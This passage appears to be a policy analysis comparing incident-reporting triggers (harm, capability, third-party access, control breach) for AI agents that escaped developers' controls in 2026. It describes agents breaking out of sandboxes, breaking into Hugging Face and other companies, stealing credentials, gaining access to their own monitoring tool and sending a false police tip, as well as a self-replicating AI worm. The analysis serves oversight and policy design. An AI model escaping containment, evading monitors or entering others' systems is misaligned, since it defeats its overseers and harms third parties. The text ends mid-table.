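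The clause was gone by September. The committee's second analysis of *SB 53* (2025) lists only the four kinds of incident that are now in the law, and describes the narrowing of the bill as a response to its opponents. One purpose of reporting stated in the act is still to let the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge", but developers don't have to report the emergence of such capabilities alone as an incident. The state does get some of this information, because large developers must send it confidential summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use.

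The best argument for the lost clause is that it would have produced reports before any harm, including about models the public had never seen. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between the models developers use internally and those they release to grow. They argue that reporting should depend on what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. By that standard, there could be more reason to report the first proof that a model can break into a company's network unaided than the tenth harmless escape from a badly built sandbox. Such a trigger also doesn't require anyone to estimate damage on someone else's computers.

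### Hugging Face and the police tip

The agents that broke into Hugging Face would meet almost any definition of having a dangerous hacking ability, since they attacked a real company without being told to. OpenAI was running the test to measure that ability, so a report might have been due even before the break-in. A regulator that received one in June could have asked how OpenAI was containing the models.

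But it would have had no particular reason to suspect OpenAI's sandbox, because a developer with an equally skilled model and a perfect sandbox would have sent the same report. The report would not have mentioned the agents that had already reached the internet or given Hugging Face anything to act on. Even after the break-in, a second report of the same ability could have left out the victim's name and what the agents took.

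The July draft might not have required a report. It covered only the first time a model reached a threshold, and it did not make clear whether that meant the first time for each model or for the developer. If it meant the developer, and OpenAI had already reported an earlier model with similar skills, the draft would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face agents.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and it needed no dangerous ability to send a false tip to the Philadelphia police. It filled in a web form, which many ordinary programs can do. A capability-based trigger would miss this escape however low a legislator set the threshold for hacking, and it would miss the visa applications for the same reason. Lowering the threshold to "can submit a form" would cover nearly every agent in use.

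A compute threshold could also exclude such cases. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents involving frontier models, but only encourages them to report incidents involving their other models. If Anthropic trained Haiku with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the act would not require a report even if the tip had led to someone's death.

### Small and openly available models

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. Research published in 2026 supports his 2024 warning.

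In June a team led from the University of Toronto demonstrated a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to the next. It ran on publicly available AI models and adapted its strategy as it spread. The team worked in a sealed laboratory, according to University of Toronto Engineering's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*. OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Adaptive AI-Powered Computer Worm Threat* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, mentions no real-world harm. Matias and Zhang consider the demonstration more worrying than that summer's escapes.

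The researchers had told the program to spread, so this was not an escape. But the ability was clearly dangerous, and it is hard to say who should have reported it. The developers of openly available models can't see what other people do with them, and the university had not trained a frontier model. The researchers published their findings, so the public found out anyway, but a private firm that made the same discovery might keep quiet.

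A month earlier, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could break into vulnerable machines and set up working copies of an AI agent there.

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (previous generation) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 (previous generation) | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, openly available | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, openly available | 33% |
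| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |

The best closed model was still far ahead. But the smaller Qwen model, which ran on a single data-centre processor, did as well as GPT-5.4 and better than a slightly older Qwen model more than four times its size. Size and compute are evidently poor guides to this ability.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes a worse guide to capability over time. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, training efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would need half as many by January 2027, when New York's law takes effect, and a tenth as many by early 2030. Developers could then build equally capable models well below the threshold. Only a handful of models exceed the threshold now, but analysts cited in Crowell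 & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law would then apply to many unremarkable models and miss some dangerous ones.

Matias and Zhang would rather base coverage on an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting it works in. They also want reporting duties to cover the businesses that deploy models as well as those that train them. This would close much of the gap, but it would give up the main advantage of covering only frontier developers, that a regulator can watch all of them closely.

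### Thresholds that models soon pass

Suppose five developers must each report the first time one of their models reaches any of four dangerous capabilities. The regulator will receive at most 20 reports, however much the models later improve. If developers must instead report every model above a threshold, the regulator could eventually receive 200 reports with roughly the same content. In either case, somebody has to keep raising the thresholds.

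Breach law has a similar problem with its lists of protected data, but the old entries stayed relevant as legislators added new ones. A list of AI capabilities needs old entries removed as well as new ones added. An ability that only one unreleased model has this year may be available next year to anyone with a single data-centre processor, and a report that another model has it would then be almost useless.

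SB 53 has no good way to update its definition of a critical safety incident. A state department must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered, and the legislature has to enact them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's legislature is active enough to amend the law itself, but that Congress can take years to do so. It recommends that any federal law let an agency adjust which incidents are reportable.

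The July draft avoided the problem by leaving the thresholds to the developers, who could update them at any time. A developer could therefore raise a threshold just before its next model reached it. Companies do revise these policies often. Anthropic's policy originally matched capability levels to required safeguards and promised to pause development if the safeguards were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company issued a substantially new version in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July, according to the title page of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Some of these revisions had nothing to do with thresholds. Anthropic described one in April, for example, as strengthening outside review of its risk reports. Still, a trigger that a company can rewrite several times a year is a weak basis for a legal duty.

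It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. An unofficial copy of Anthropic's February announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that thresholds were much more ambiguous than the company had expected. Models knew enough biology to pass the readily available tests, but that was too little evidence for a strong public case that the risk was high. A developer in that position could honestly argue for or against reporting, much like a company deciding whether a risk-of-harm exemption covers a missing laptop.

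### Developers that test more report more

Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, each with six of ten listed abilities. If one developer tests for all ten and the other for only three, chosen at random, the first will report six and the second, on average, about two. The regulator would conclude that the more careful developer had the more dangerous model. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to skip a risk assessment or do it badly if a reporting duty depends on it and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

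Reporting duties can also discourage operators from looking for escapes, but an undetected escape usually leaves logs that an auditor can check later, while an ability that nobody has tested for leaves none. Outsiders can test a model once it is public, but they can't reach unreleased models, where early warning would be most valuable. A developer can also run all the right tests but give the model too little time or too few tools to succeed. Even thorough tests may understate a model's ability because, Matias and Zhang warn, some training methods give models an incentive to mislead testers.

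Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum set of tests. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that no company suffers for finding a problem. They favour regular reports on unreleased models too. These suit abilities better than incident reports do, because an ability has no obvious date on which it "happened" and a developer that must report every quarter can't avoid the duty by finding nothing. California's quarterly summaries already work roughly this way, but developers choose their own tests.

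### Using capability to rank escapes

Capability is more useful for judging how serious an escape is than for deciding whether one has happened. Suppose an agent gets onto the internet through a connection that someone left open, and staff stop it an hour later. They may need weeks to find out what it did. The regulator has good reason to look at the case the same day if staff already know that the model can break into computers unaided, but the case can probably wait if the model is a weak one that was summarising documents. A developer that tests its models knows what they can do before an escape, but may not know what harm was done until long afterwards.

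Ranking escapes this way would still give developers some reason to test less, because an untested model might look harmless. The law could remove that reason by treating an untested model as highly capable until its developer shows otherwise. Testing would then usually lower the ranking of an escape. The hospital breach rule similarly puts the burden of proof on the hospital.

Lawmakers could choose which models to cover in a similar way, using compute as a first filter and letting regulators add smaller models that do well on tests of dangerous abilities, much as the EU's rules allow. Adding those models would achieve little if the law still excused developers from reporting what their smaller models do.

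Neither use of capability should cause a weak model's escapes to be overlooked. The Philadelphia tip would rank near the bottom of any scale based on hacking skill, but it could have sent detectives after an invented suspect. A severity scale therefore also has to account for what the agent could reach. A small model with access to a hospital's records may need to rank higher than a model with strong hacking skills in an isolated environment.

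## Would a trigger based on access to other people's systems catch an escape?

A third-party-access trigger requires a report when an agent enters or alters someone else's system without permission, regardless of the damage. Computer crime law is a closer model for this trigger than breach notification law, because lawyers have argued for decades over what "access" and "permission" mean in computer crime cases.

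### Why a reporting duty can ignore intent

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists what a company must show to win a civil claim under it. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or gone beyond the access it had. The defendant must also have obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year.

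A reporting trigger needs to require only that an agent accessed someone else's system without authorisation. Requiring a minimum loss as well would bring back the problems of a harm-based trigger, and requiring that the agent obtained information could miss one that deletes records or plants malicious code.

Intent is the hardest element to apply to an escape. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that reports on the Hugging Face attack would read something like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). But no employee chose to attack Hugging Face. The Department of Justice's policy for federal prosecutors, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, requires them to prove that the defendant knew at the time what made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff did not connect the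 attack to their agents until a week after it ended. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the present statute for a charge.

Some lawyers think the CFAA could still apply. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point to its provision on recklessly causing damage, and argue that a company might be reckless if it runs a model that is skilled at hacking, with its safeguards off and a connection to outside networks. However, the provision covers only someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, so recklessness about the damage is not enough. They also cite the conviction of Robert Morris, upheld in 1991, for a program that spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. But Morris had released his program onto the network himself,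 while OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, gave Johnson a simpler argument. Only the first company whose agents broke into other people's systems could say it didn't know they might, so any later break-in is at least "knowing". If courts accepted this, any report a company filed could become evidence against it after its next escape, which would give companies a reason not to file.

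Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for their agents' hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Operators would be liable if they knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage. Developers would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Under this bill, a court would still have to work out what people at the company knew or should have known. Ohm would go further and make developers liable regardless of what they knew, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

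A reporting duty can leave these questions to the courts. Intent matters in criminal law because a conviction brings punishment, but a victim needs to change its passwords whether or not anyone meant to steal them. Breach law already works this way, since the GDPR can require a report when someone sends a letter to the wrong address by mistake.

The law would still have to distinguish escapes from hacking that someone ordered, which is a matter for the police. The agent's instructions usually show which of the two happened, but they need careful reading. In one case, Anthropic told Claude to break into a fictional company, and Claude attacked a real one with the same name. The trigger should therefore exclude an event only if someone told the agent to enter that real system.

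### Whose system, and what counts as entering it?

Ownership is usually clear, but a system's maker, owner and user can all be different parties. The package server that OpenAI's agents took over ran JFrog's software but belonged to OpenAI, so the trigger would not have applied. JFrog still needed to know about the flaw. When agents took over a customer's workspace at the cloud provider Modal, both Modal and the customer had an interest in hearing about it, and a sensible law would treat both as third parties.

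The meaning of "access" has become less certain since August, when a federal appeals court ruled in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shops on Amazon through its users' own accounts. According to Cooley, the court held that access means "entering a computer system itself" and that it was the user who had done so. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes a passage describing the agent as "a tool, not a person".

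Under a reporting law that used this reasoning, an escape might not count as access by anyone, because the agent isn't a person and no user sent it into the other system. The court said that an agent with more autonomy, or one that contacts a website's servers directly, might be treated differently. But legislators don't need to wait for another ruling. They can define the event as something the agent does and make the operator responsible for reporting it.

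"Entering" should include getting code to run on someone else's machine. As far as Anthropic's account shows, Claude never logged in to most of the 15 systems that ran its malicious Python package, but the effect on their owners was much the same as if it had. The code from the British test also ran briefly in a member of the public's isolated test environment, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Scanning alone should not count, because notifying the owners of the thousands of targets that one Claude model scanned would have given them little information they could use.

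### What counts as permission?

Many websites forbid bots in their terms of use. If breaking those terms counted as access without permission, a website's owner could create a reporting duty for every operator by adding a sentence to terms that few people read. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that site owners will claim more control than they need if the law backs them.

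US computer crime law has largely moved away from this approach. The Department of Justice will not prosecute someone just for breaking the terms of a website open to the public. It looks for limits set by code or configuration, and accepts that even a barrier that fails can show that the owner wanted to keep people out. A court has also held that viewing LinkedIn pages without logging in could not be access "without authorization", according to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026).

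An owner can still withdraw permission by telling someone directly to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that, under an earlier appeals court decision, a platform can do this even when its users have agreed to share their accounts. A reporting law could adopt the same rule, because an operator that has received a clear letter knows it no longer has permission.

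The choice of limit largely determines the number of reports. Suppose a developer's agents open 100 million outside pages a month. If one visit in 100 breaks a site's terms or its rules for automated visitors, a trigger based on those violations would produce a million reports a month. If one visit in 10,000 ends with the agent submitting something that nobody asked for, a trigger based on submissions would produce 10,000. If one in 10 million gets past a login, a trigger based on break-ins would produce 10. These rates are invented, but Anthropic's search of its transcripts suggests that real break-ins are rare too.

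The table applies three narrower limits to events from 2026 and to one ordinary visit.

| Event | Got past a technical barrier | Used credentials without permission | Changed or submitted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude enters a company's system with a weak password | Yes | Yes | Only if it then alters something |
| Claude enters a company's system through a connection that asks for no login | Arguably not | No | Only if it then alters something |
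| OpenAI agents create a repository with Hugging Face users' credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude submits visa applications and a false police tip | No | No | Yes |
| Claude creates short links to get around a limit in its own web tool | Probably not | No | Yes |
| An agent reads a public page whose terms forbid bots | No | No | No |

None of these limits is good enough alone. The first two miss a system that its owner left unprotected by mistake. According to Lowenstein Sandler, that was one of the ways Claude got into the three companies. The third covers the police tip, but it also covers every short link. If each submission counted separately, the dormant German wiki would have produced about 18,000 reports by itself.

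A workable trigger could combine the first two limits and add three other events: running code on a third party's machine, reaching data the owner had clearly not published, and altering or deleting data that someone else put there. "Clearly not published" is open to some argument, but an operator could often decide by looking at what the agent found. For example, a file of customers' passwords is not meant for visitors, even if no login page protects it.

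### Which cases fall inside?

This trigger would cover the Medicare portal and the companies that Claude and Gemini entered, as well as Hugging Face. No one would have to estimate the damage first or decide whether the agents had deceived their developer. Anthropic's first account understated the damage, but it was already clear that Claude had got in.

The trigger would also cover one of the early warnings at OpenAI, the repository that agents created on Hugging Face's platform in May. If OpenAI noticed the repository at the time, Hugging Face would have learned from a report that OpenAI's agents were using its customers' credentials. The report might not have prevented the July attack, but Hugging Face might have suspected the agents sooner.

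The trigger may not cover the visa applications or the police tip. Claude used forms that anyone may fill in, and the Justice Department's policy distinguishes entering a system without permission from misusing a service one was allowed to use. On that reasoning, both cases fall outside the trigger. To include them, a legislator could add a clause on uninstructed submissions to public authorities, which might act on false information. This clause would produce far fewer reports than one on submissions in general.

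The trigger clearly does not cover OpenAI's own computers, so it would have missed both the break-in there on 19 July and the scanning in June. It also would not cover an agent that used its owner's password to empty the owner's mailbox. The mail provider owns that system, but the agent had permission to log in.

### Whose agent was it?

A victim can often tell that someone has broken in, but not who it was. Hugging Face reported the intrusion into its systems to the police, according to Lowenstein Sandler, but learned where it came from only when OpenAI told it. Two bills in Congress would make agents easier to identify.

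Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI went public, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It would have the Federal Trade Commission keep a registry of trusted agents and require agents to make clear to outside websites that they are validly authorised, according to a summary of the draft from Warner's office (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in September, would have NIST write standards for tamper-proof logs of what agents do. Organisations would also keep a continuous inventory of their agents. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them.

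*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering each agent before it acts, so that there is a record of who is legally answerable for it. Agents can create sub-agents, which would also need to be registered. Otherwise an organisation would have to reject its own agents' work or admit unregistered agents.

This kind of identification works best for agents that follow the rules, because an escaped agent may not present its registered identity. In the British test, the agent that had invented false identities considered starting again under a new one after someone challenged it. Other agents in the test reused credentials that earlier agents had left behind, so even a genuine credential did not show which agent was acting.

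Logs that the agent can't change are therefore more useful than identity badges for tracing an escape. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. A regulator could then send a victim's evidence, such as the time of the attack and the accounts involved, to the main developers and require them to search their records. This could have saved at most four days in the Hugging Face case, between the company's announcement on 16 July and OpenAI's discovery on 20 July. It would not have helped Anthropic's first three victims, because they had noticed nothing.

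### Who should have to report?

The operator should have the main duty to report, because it set the agent's task and can stop it. But the operator is not always the first to know. An outside lab was running Gemini when the model entered three companies' systems, and a developer may spot a break-in by a customer's agent before the customer does.

Under the GDPR, a processor, which handles personal data on another organisation's behalf, must tell that organisation (the controller) about a breach without undue delay. The controller then decides whether the regulator and the people affected need to know. Agents should be covered by a similar duty, but one that requires the developer and the customer to tell each other. The lab would tell Google as well as reporting the break-ins, and a developer that noticed a customer's agent in someone else's system would tell the customer. If the customer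 then did nothing, the developer would have to file the report itself.

One report per event would be enough if it named everyone involved. Three separate duties to report to the regulator could produce duplicates, as happened with the hacked Dutch IT suppliers. But if the agent runs on a model that anyone can download, only the operator could report.

Requiring victims to report as well would burden organisations that did nothing wrong and may know very little. If they lost personal data, they may already have duties under breach law. It would be better to let them report voluntarily, which Wei and Heim say incident systems can do. Their reports would help the regulator check whether operators are reporting break-ins. Suppose victims reported 40 break-ins that the regulator traced to agents, and operators had already reported 10 of them. That would suggest that operators were reporting about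 a quarter of such events, although break-ins that victims notice may not be typical.

Operators should also have to tell the victims directly. The trigger makes this fairly simple, because the system an agent entered usually identifies the organisation to warn. Arnold and Llerena want policymakers to ask how quickly a developer alerted the affected parties, and would let governments pass warnings to other companies with the same weakness. Some victims are hard for an operator to reach, such as the users who dealt with the false accounts in the British test. AISI worked through GitHub, which suspended the agent's account and helped to notify those users.

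## Should any breach of the developer's own controls be reportable?

An agent that takes over its own operator's computers has not entered anyone else's system and usually has not injured anyone, so triggers based on harm or third-party access don't require a report. A control-breach trigger does, because it depends only on whether the agent defeated limits its operator set. The fullest wording for such a trigger is in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The guidance is voluntary, but a legislator who wanted a ready-made definition would probably start with it.

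### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by "one or more" agents that compromise their operator's limits. This wording lets an operator treat the actions of the 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board as a single incident. That would prevent some duplicate reports, but the definition doesn't specify where one incident ends and the next begins.

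An action should not count as "instructed" just because an operator gave the agent general encouragement. According to Neely, Trajectory Labs gave the agents that attacked Epoch AI's website an impossible task and told them never to give up. It did not tell them to attack Epoch or impersonate its staff, so those actions were uninstructed.

The agencies treat an action as instructed if it results from an attacker's commands or from a hidden weakness that someone deliberately built into the model. Hoefer explains that in these cases someone is trying to make the system misbehave, whereas in a control incident it misbehaves without being told to. Filtering out hostile text may stop such attacks, but control incidents call for a better-behaved agent or a stronger sandbox.

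A binding law would have to close two loopholes in this exclusion. An operator could blame an attacker whom nobody can identify, so the law should require it to produce some evidence that the attacker existed. The law should also say that another escaped agent is not an "attacker". In July some of OpenAI's agents used keys that earlier agents had left behind, and an escape should not count as an instructed action just because one agent left a note for another.

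The limits can be "explicit or implicit", and include policies as well as technical barriers. The word "implicit" is needed to cover cases in which the way out was already open. Anthropic had not forbidden Claude to fill in forms, but it obviously did not want a false murder tip sent to the police. If only written rules counted, an operator could reduce its reports by writing fewer rules. The drawback of including implicit limits is that people can argue afterwards about what an operator implied. The agencies also advise operators to state the scope of each task clearly, which would reduce such disputes.

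Breaking a limit is a control incident only if the limit defines the task or protects human oversight. For example, an agent that ignores a rule about the format of its answers has not caused a control incident. The definition applies during development, testing and ordinary use, whether or not there is an outside victim.

Control incidents overlap with cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or information is the target. The Hugging Face break-in was both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. Claude's visa applications look like only a control incident, as would an agent's unauthorised use of physical machinery. A human thief who stole a model's weights would cause only a cybersecurity incident.

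The guidance counts an event as a near miss only if it poses a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. An example is an agent that tries a stolen password on the sandbox's gateway and fails only because staff had changed it that morning. Safety researchers often use the term more broadly. CNA (2025), a study of near-miss reporting for the US Defense Department, applies it to events that could have had serious consequences but had few or none. The British test was a near miss by that definition but an incident by the agencies'.

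Notifying the government is the ninth of the guidance's ten practices. According to Hoefer, the guidance provides channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with all three agencies. It also asks operators to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. The White House task force is designing a separate process under Emil Michael, a senior defence official. Its remit includes jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules, so some attacks that the guidance excludes may still be reported to the government through that process.

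### What OpenAI would have had to report

The break-in at OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July fits every part of the definition. A regulator would have learned from a full report that OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, and that the agents had obtained credentials for the tool meant to monitor them. Both facts are important evidence of whether OpenAI could contain its models, even without an outside victim.

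The trigger would have been more useful earlier in the summer. The agents' access to the internet in May and their takeover of the package server, discovered on 5 July, were control incidents, and the suspicious scanning in June was probably at least a near miss. Neither California's current law nor a third-party-access trigger would have covered any of the three.

The guidance also advises operators to verify and strengthen containment before they restart their agents. A regulator that knew about the May event could have asked what OpenAI had done to follow that advice. A report on the 5 July event would have left the regulator little time to ask, because OpenAI resumed testing two days later.

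Such reports would also help the government check developers' promises. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. Reports of failed controls would be some of the best evidence on whether those layers work.

### Agents break small rules all the time

The agencies tell operators to expect agents to "frequently" find and exploit weaknesses and badly configured systems. Parekh wrote in the newsletter post *AI* (September 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for. The Dutch privacy regulator receives a similar number of breach reports each year, but from an entire economy. Many of the agents' episodes were probably closer to Claude's short links than to the Hugging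 Face attack.

People cannot read all the records in which such events appear. According to Johnson, METR president Chris Painter told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor the models they test because there is so much data. A developer might come to treat an event as significant only if its monitor flagged it, and could then halve its reports by making the monitor less sensitive.

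The definition of "significant" therefore has to exclude nearly all of these events but still include the few that matter. The agencies mention two factors that affect severity, what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, but they leave a common scoring system to future work. For now they advise each organisation to set its own criteria and scores, so two developers could reasonably judge the same event differently.

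In its announcement of the joint guidance, NSA (2026) wrote that control incidents involve significant actions "with real-world impacts", a condition that the joint definition does not include. If a law used the word "significant" without defining it, a developer could cite the announcement as a reason not to report an agent that broke out and did nothing further.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced plans to update NIST's general advice on cyber incidents and to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility.

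### Three tests of significance

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, says a definition can fail by being too narrow, too wide or too complicated. A complicated definition takes longer to apply, and the harm may continue in the meantime. Three possible tests would make "significant" more precise.

The simplest is real-world impact, taken from the NSA's announcement.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) contains the second. Before deploying a system, its developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the system does not threaten national security. The developer would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in the case. If one claim was that agents under test could not reach the internet, the developer would have to report an agent that got online for a minute, whatever it did there.

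The third test borrows from breach law. Most states no longer excuse a company from reporting the theft of encrypted data if the thief also took the key, a rule that Kesari linked to less identity theft. A sandbox protects outsiders from an agent much as encryption protects data from a thief. A law could therefore excuse operators from reporting broken rules inside a sandbox as long as the sandbox, the monitoring and the means of stopping the agent all held. Operators would lose the exemption if an agent got past any of these or obtained the equivalent of a key, such as administrator rights. They would also have to report if they could not tell whether all three had held.

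The table applies the three tests to some borderline events. The first is invented.

| Event | Real-world impact? | Weakens a claim in the developer's case? | Containment failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent opens a file it should have left alone, inside its sandbox | No | Probably not | No |
| Claude uses short links to get around a limit in its web tool | Hardly | Only if the case relied on that limit | Only if that limit was there to contain it |
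| OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes share a message board | Not by itself | Yes, if the case assumed they could not coordinate | Yes |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet in May | Not by itself | Yes, if the case said they could not | Yes |
| Trajectory Labs' agents find their way back to Epoch's live site after the company redirects them to a copy | Arguably | Yes, if the case relied on the redirection | Yes |
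| Claude sends the police a false tip | Arguably | Probably not | No, because it already had access to the live web |

The impact test is the weakest because it would discard the May warning. Like a harm-based trigger, it leads to a report only after the agent has done something outside.

The second test has the best rationale, because it makes events reportable when they undermine something the government was relying on. But developers would write the claims themselves, and a vague case would produce few reports. The proposal also requires a case only before deployment, whereas the known escapes of 2026 happened mostly in tests, so developers would need to write one before testing as well. Deciding whether an event has weakened a claim could take time, which is the third failure Apollo Research describes.

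The containment test is the easiest to check, because logs should usually record whether an agent reached an outside network, obtained administrator rights or interfered with its monitor. The test also gives operators a reason to take precautions, since an operator with a strong sandbox has less to report.

A breach trigger with an exemption based on safeguards works badly for agents that have no sandbox, including the one that sent the police tip and any assistant with access to its owner's real email. Their operators have no safeguard to justify an exemption, but requiring them to report every small breach would again produce too many reports. A trigger based on third-party access, with an added clause on submissions to public authorities, suits these agents better.

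### Should near misses and internal tests count?

GovAI recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of the most serious near misses, and plans for fixing the failures, which regulators would follow up on. Several jurisdictions already require incident reports, but GovAI argues that these requirements must have important gaps, because the public learned of the recent escapes only from independent researchers, government testers, the victims and the developers' own disclosures.

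The proposal on training and testing is the easier one to defend. Most of the known escapes happened in tests, and OpenAI itself has asked California to cover models in training and evaluation. The containment test largely answers the objection that developers would test less aggressively, because they would have no duty to report even serious misbehavior inside a working sandbox.

The effect of making near misses reportable depends on the existing trigger. California's law mostly requires serious harm before an incident is reportable, so nearly every escape so far would count as a near miss, and adding near misses would have much the same effect as adopting a control-breach trigger. If a trigger already covers harmless escapes, near misses are mainly failed attempts, and there could be far more of those.

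Suppose a developer's agents make 1,000 attempts to leave a sandbox that blocks 90% of them, so 100 succeed. If the developer improves the sandbox to block 99%, only 10 succeed, but it still has 1,000 events to report because blocked attempts count too. The agencies' definition would leave out attempts that never had a realistic chance of success, though somebody would have to decide which those were.

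Near-miss reports can also reveal weaknesses that nobody has fixed. When OpenAI's agents took over the package server in early July, they exploited a flaw in JFrog's software. Other companies presumably used the same software, so a public report before JFrog had fixed the flaw could have helped attackers. Regulators would have to keep such reports confidential at first, so outsiders could not immediately check how well the regulators were handling them.

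As with reports of dangerous abilities, the duty could also make careful developers look worse than careless ones. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which would protect developers that report early and candidly.

### How aviation handles near misses

In US aviation, most near-miss reporting is voluntary. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 confidential reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. To handle this volume, analysts with aviation experience screen the reports as they arrive and analyse only some in full. They also warn the authorities about urgent hazards and remove details that could identify the people involved. NASA cautions that the number of reports on a problem does not show how common it is, because reporting is voluntary.

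Separately from this scheme, aircraft operators must immediately tell the national accident investigator about a short list of events, even if nobody is hurt. These include in-flight fires and flight control failures. The rule names the events, so an airline doesn't have to decide whether a fire was "significant".

A law on escapes could do the same, listing the containment failures that operators must report and leaving lesser near misses to a voluntary channel. Wei and Heim discuss similar combinations of mandatory thresholds and voluntary reporting. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also distinguishes formal reports to a designated authority from a continuous exchange for collective learning among developers, researchers, governments and civil society.

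Near misses are worth collecting only if they share some causes with serious incidents. CNA cautiously suggests that analysing them may reveal shared precursors. The OpenAI case supports this, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had reached the internet through the same package server that agents had taken control of a few days earlier.

However, a voluntary channel may work less well for AI than for aviation. If a pilot does not report an incident, a co-pilot or controller still may, but each AI developer holds the records of its own tests. If one of the few frontier developers chose not to take part, a regulator could lose a large share of the evidence.

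## How would the four triggers compare on the 2026 cases, and how many reports would each bring?

The table below applies the four triggers to the eight cases from 2026. Each trigger could be worded in several ways, so the results are for these versions:

- **Harm:** a third party has suffered death, injury or a loss of data or money.
- **Capability:** a model shows for the first time that it can carry out a cyberattack unaided.
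- **Third-party access:** an agent gets past a technical barrier, misuses credentials, runs code on a third party's machine, reaches data that the owner clearly had not published, or alters someone else's data.
- **Control breach:** the definition of a control incident by NIST, NSA and CISA, including the word "significant".

| Case | Harm | Capability | Third-party access | Control breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
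| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | Caught: theft of credentials and code | Caught: a report was due by then at the latest | Caught: a break-in | Caught: agents left a sealed sandbox |
| OpenAI agents on OpenAI's own computers | Missed: no outside victim | Doubtful: OpenAI might already have reported the models | Missed: no third party | Caught: agents gained administrator access |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | Doubtful: depends on what it took | Doubtful: depends on how it got in | Caught: a break-in | Caught: nobody told it to enter |
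| Claude in other companies' systems | Caught: theft of data, deleted records | Doubtful: it used basic techniques | Caught: break-ins | Caught: it went beyond the implied scope |
| Gemini in three companies | Doubtful: depends on what it took | Doubtful: depends on how it got in | Caught: break-ins | Caught: nobody told it to enter |
| AISI test | Missed: AISI found no harm | Doubtful: the main attack failed | Doubtful: its code ran only where a wary stranger opened it | Caught: it went beyond the implied scope |
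| Claude's visa applications | Missed: none found | Missed: filling in a form takes no dangerous ability | Missed: anyone may use the form | Doubtful: perhaps not "significant" |
| Claude's police tip | Missed: none found | Missed: same reason | Missed: same reason | Doubtful: its instructions did not rule out forms |

The next table gives each trigger's recall on the eight cases. The lower figure counts doubtful cases as missed and the higher one counts them as caught.

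| Trigger | Caught | Doubtful | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 2 | 2 | 25–50% |
| Capability | 1 | 5 | 13–75% |
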